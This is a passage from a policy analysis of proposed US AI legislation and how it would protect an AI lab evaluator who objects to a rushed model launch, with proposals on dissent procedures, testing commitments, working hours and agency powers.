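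The other federal proposal began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has one section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers and another on the "federalization" of state laws. Its sponsors later split the 269-page draft into separate bills and put its safety rules for developers into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

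### Could Congress cancel California's protections?

Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption. Technology companies want a single national rule because state laws are multiplying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The case for a single rule is weaker for retaliation than for other AI issues. A start-up may struggle to follow 50 sets of AI rules, but a lab that punishes nobody for reporting a danger complies with every state's rules against retaliation.

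The June draft would have pre-empted state laws on how developers build AI models for three years. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Retaliation is not on that list, so SB 53's whistleblower sections might survive. But the evaluator's best claim in California depends on a transparency rule, the duty to follow a published safety framework. If Congress cancelled that duty, her complaint about the framework could lose its protection even though California's whistleblower statute had not changed.

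Much would depend on what Congress put in place of the state duty. If a federal law required labs to follow their frameworks, skipping a promised test would break federal law. S. 1792 would then protect anyone in the country who reported it, and section 1102.5 would still protect her in California, because it also covers breaches of federal law. That would leave her better off than she is now, but she would be worse off if Congress cancelled the state duty without creating a federal one.

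On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would set a federal minimum standard and let more protective state laws stand. SB 53's rule on frameworks should then survive wherever it is stricter than the federal rule. Her office had not published the full text by 29 November, and courts might disagree about which law is more protective when each is stricter on some points.

### The evaluator under S. 1792

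| What she does | Would S. 1792 protect it? | What else could protect her in California? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tells her manager that the launch is unsafe | Yes, if she identifies a substantial and specific danger | SB 53, above its much higher threshold |
| (b) Says that the lab's safety framework promises the full test | Doubtful | Section 1102.5, through SB 53's rule on frameworks |
| (c) Protests against the hours with two colleagues | No | Section 7 of federal labour law |
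| (d) Refuses to sign off | No | Section 1102.5(c), if signing would break the law |

Under act (a), losing ten hours of testing is still not a specific danger. She has a good claim if early results show the model helping with a weapon and the lab plans to launch without finding out how much it helps, because that looks like a failure to respond.

The broken promise in act (b) breaches California law, but the bill's definition mentions only federal law. She could argue that advertising a test and then skipping it deceives customers, which the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids. A court might accept that, but the state claim is much simpler, and she could still bring it if S. 1792 became law.

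In act (d), the bill would protect the reasons she gives but not the refusal itself. The lab could say that it dismissed her only for refusing a task, but it would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. It might well succeed if it had dismissed others for refusing instructions.

### Protection for objecting and refusing

Congress could close the gap in act (d) with one clause forbidding a lab to punish someone for objecting to a launch, or for declining to certify a safety test, if she reasonably believes that the test is incomplete or the launch dangerous. New York already protects objections and refusals, but the words "test is incomplete" would be new. With them, she would not have to prove what the missing experiments would have shown.

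The clause can leave the launch decision with management, which employers would object to losing. It could cover only the evaluator's own signature, so executives could still launch without it. If they ask somebody else to sign, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch, that person should have comparable expertise, and the lab should have to record that the first evaluator declined.

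Some employees would object strategically, for example because they expect a bad review. Requiring a reasonable belief would exclude baseless objections, and a company that had documented poor work before the objection could still dismiss the employee. A few strategic objectors would keep their jobs longer than they deserve. Honest false alarms would be more common, since evaluators work from incomplete results, but they would do little harm as long as an objection did not automatically stop a launch.

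### Testing time in the published framework

SB 53 leaves a gap on how long testing should last. Legislators could fill it by requiring each lab to publish the experiments it will run before a launch and the minimum time it will allow for them. An employee who saw managers cut the experiments or the time could then point to a published commitment that the lab had broken.

A minimum number of hours would be a poor rule on its own. Two evaluators working five eight-hour days would complete an 80-hour test in a week, perhaps with better results than one exhausted person. Automation may also make a test faster without making it worse, as OpenAI argued when reporters asked about its shorter timelines. The main commitment should therefore be the list of experiments, with a minimum time to guard against rushing.

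Labs would write their own minimums and be tempted to set them low, so someone else would have to judge whether they were adequate. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the June draft would have licensed independent organisations to assess developers' frameworks, with audits twice a year for the largest developers. An auditor could reject a framework that allowed only one night for a biological-weapons test. This would work only if the auditors had the expertise and did not depend on the lab's goodwill for their next contract.

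Labs would also complain about losing time to competitors. A legal minimum reduces that problem among American companies, because it binds careless labs as well as careful ones, but it doesn't help against foreign labs. Some launches may even make people safer, such as a tool for fixing software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A law could allow an exception for those launches if the chief executive approved it in writing and the lab told the regulator the same day.

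### A written dissent and a two-day review

The evaluator's objection has little effect if the people who could delay the launch never see it. A deadline rule could require a faster procedure than SB 53's quarterly summaries:

1. The objector writes one page listing the missing experiments and why they matter. Her manager adds a reply.
2. The page goes to a committee of the board before the launch.
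3. A reviewer outside the product team answers within two working days.
4. Until then, the lab may not dismiss the objector, cut her pay or move her to other work because of the objection.
5. If the reviewer finds that a promised experiment is missing, the launch waits until the lab runs it or the board votes in writing to go ahead.

If the evaluator objected on Wednesday morning, she would have an answer before the Friday launch. An objection on Friday morning could delay the launch until the next week, so the rule should require staff to object within a day of learning about the cut.

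The cost of the delays depends on how often people object. Suppose a lab makes 12 launches a year, staff object to half of them, and each objection leads to a review that delays the launch by two days. The delays then total 12 days a year. If each delay costs the lab $20 million, the reviews are worth their cost to society as long as more than one in 50 prevents $1 billion of damage. Nobody knows the real figures. But the lab would pay the $20 million while other people would suffer most of the damage, which is a good reason not to let the lab alone decide whether to delay a launch.

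A written dissent would also become evidence if the model later caused harm. That gives executives a reason to read it carefully, but also a reason to keep evaluators out of the meetings where they set launch dates, so that nobody can write one. A ban on retaliation would not solve this, because executives could exclude evaluators before anyone had objected. The law could instead entitle whoever signs off a test to see the schedule, the test plan and all the results, and invalidate any signature obtained without them. Executives could still set a date privately, but they would have to show it to the evaluator before she signed.

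### Hours for people who sign off tests

Legislators could cap working hours only for the few people whose signatures a launch needs. A minimum of eleven hours' rest between working days, as in Europe, would rule out the evaluator's fourteen-hour shifts. The lab could waive the limit to deal with an attack or an escaped model, but not to meet a launch date.

A cap on working hours would cost labs money and might be hard to meet, since few people are qualified to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. Some of them also like working long hours. The larger problem is that a cap could reduce the amount of testing if the launch date stayed the same. A cap therefore makes sense only if the lab also commits to running the experiments, so that a lab short of time has to add staff or move the date.

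### Contractors, outside evaluators and secrets

S. 1792 would protect an independent contractor whom a lab pays directly, but it would do less for an employee of an outside evaluation firm. The firm could not punish her for reporting a danger, but the bill does not clearly stop the lab from ending the firm's access or giving its next contract to a less critical firm. A deadline rule could forbid the lab from doing either because of an unwelcome finding. Labs would reply that they must be free to drop a firm that does poor work, and a court would have trouble telling whether a lab dropped a firm for its work or its findings. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory third-party testing. If a regulator chose the testers, the lab would have less power over them.

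The most serious objection to wider coverage is that it lets more people disclose secrets. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may produce dangerous instructions. S. 1792 would let an employee take such results to the office of any member of Congress, where staff may have no secure way to store them. Excluding contractors from coverage would not solve this problem, because they see the results anyway.

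A better solution is to limit what people disclose and to whom. The law could let an employee tell an approved evaluator, or any listed public body, which promised experiments the lab had skipped. Employees could send dangerous results and model designs only to an agency with secure storage. The law would not protect anyone who sent either to a journalist. Most complaints about deadlines would fit within these limits.

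### An agency that can act before Friday

Under S. 1792, the Labor Department would handle retaliation complaints, and staff could report dangers to "the appropriate regulatory official". But no agency is in charge of approving launches, so even a fully protected report could reach nobody able to act on it.

The FRONTIER Act would partly fill that gap. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An unfinished test would seldom show such a risk. For a deadline rule, the agency would need a smaller power that it could use sooner, such as ordering a lab to run a promised experiment before release. It would also need people on duty who could understand a report within a day or two, and Congress would have to pay salaries high enough to recruit them from the labs.

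The June draft would have placed a Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Commerce Department. Its tasks would have included measuring national security risks, so it might have had the right experts. But the center would also have had to speed up the adoption of AI and help keep the United States ahead. An agency with both jobs would hesitate to delay a leading American model over one evaluator's report. Congress could give the power to an office with no duty to promote the industry, although that office would have to build its expertise from nothing.
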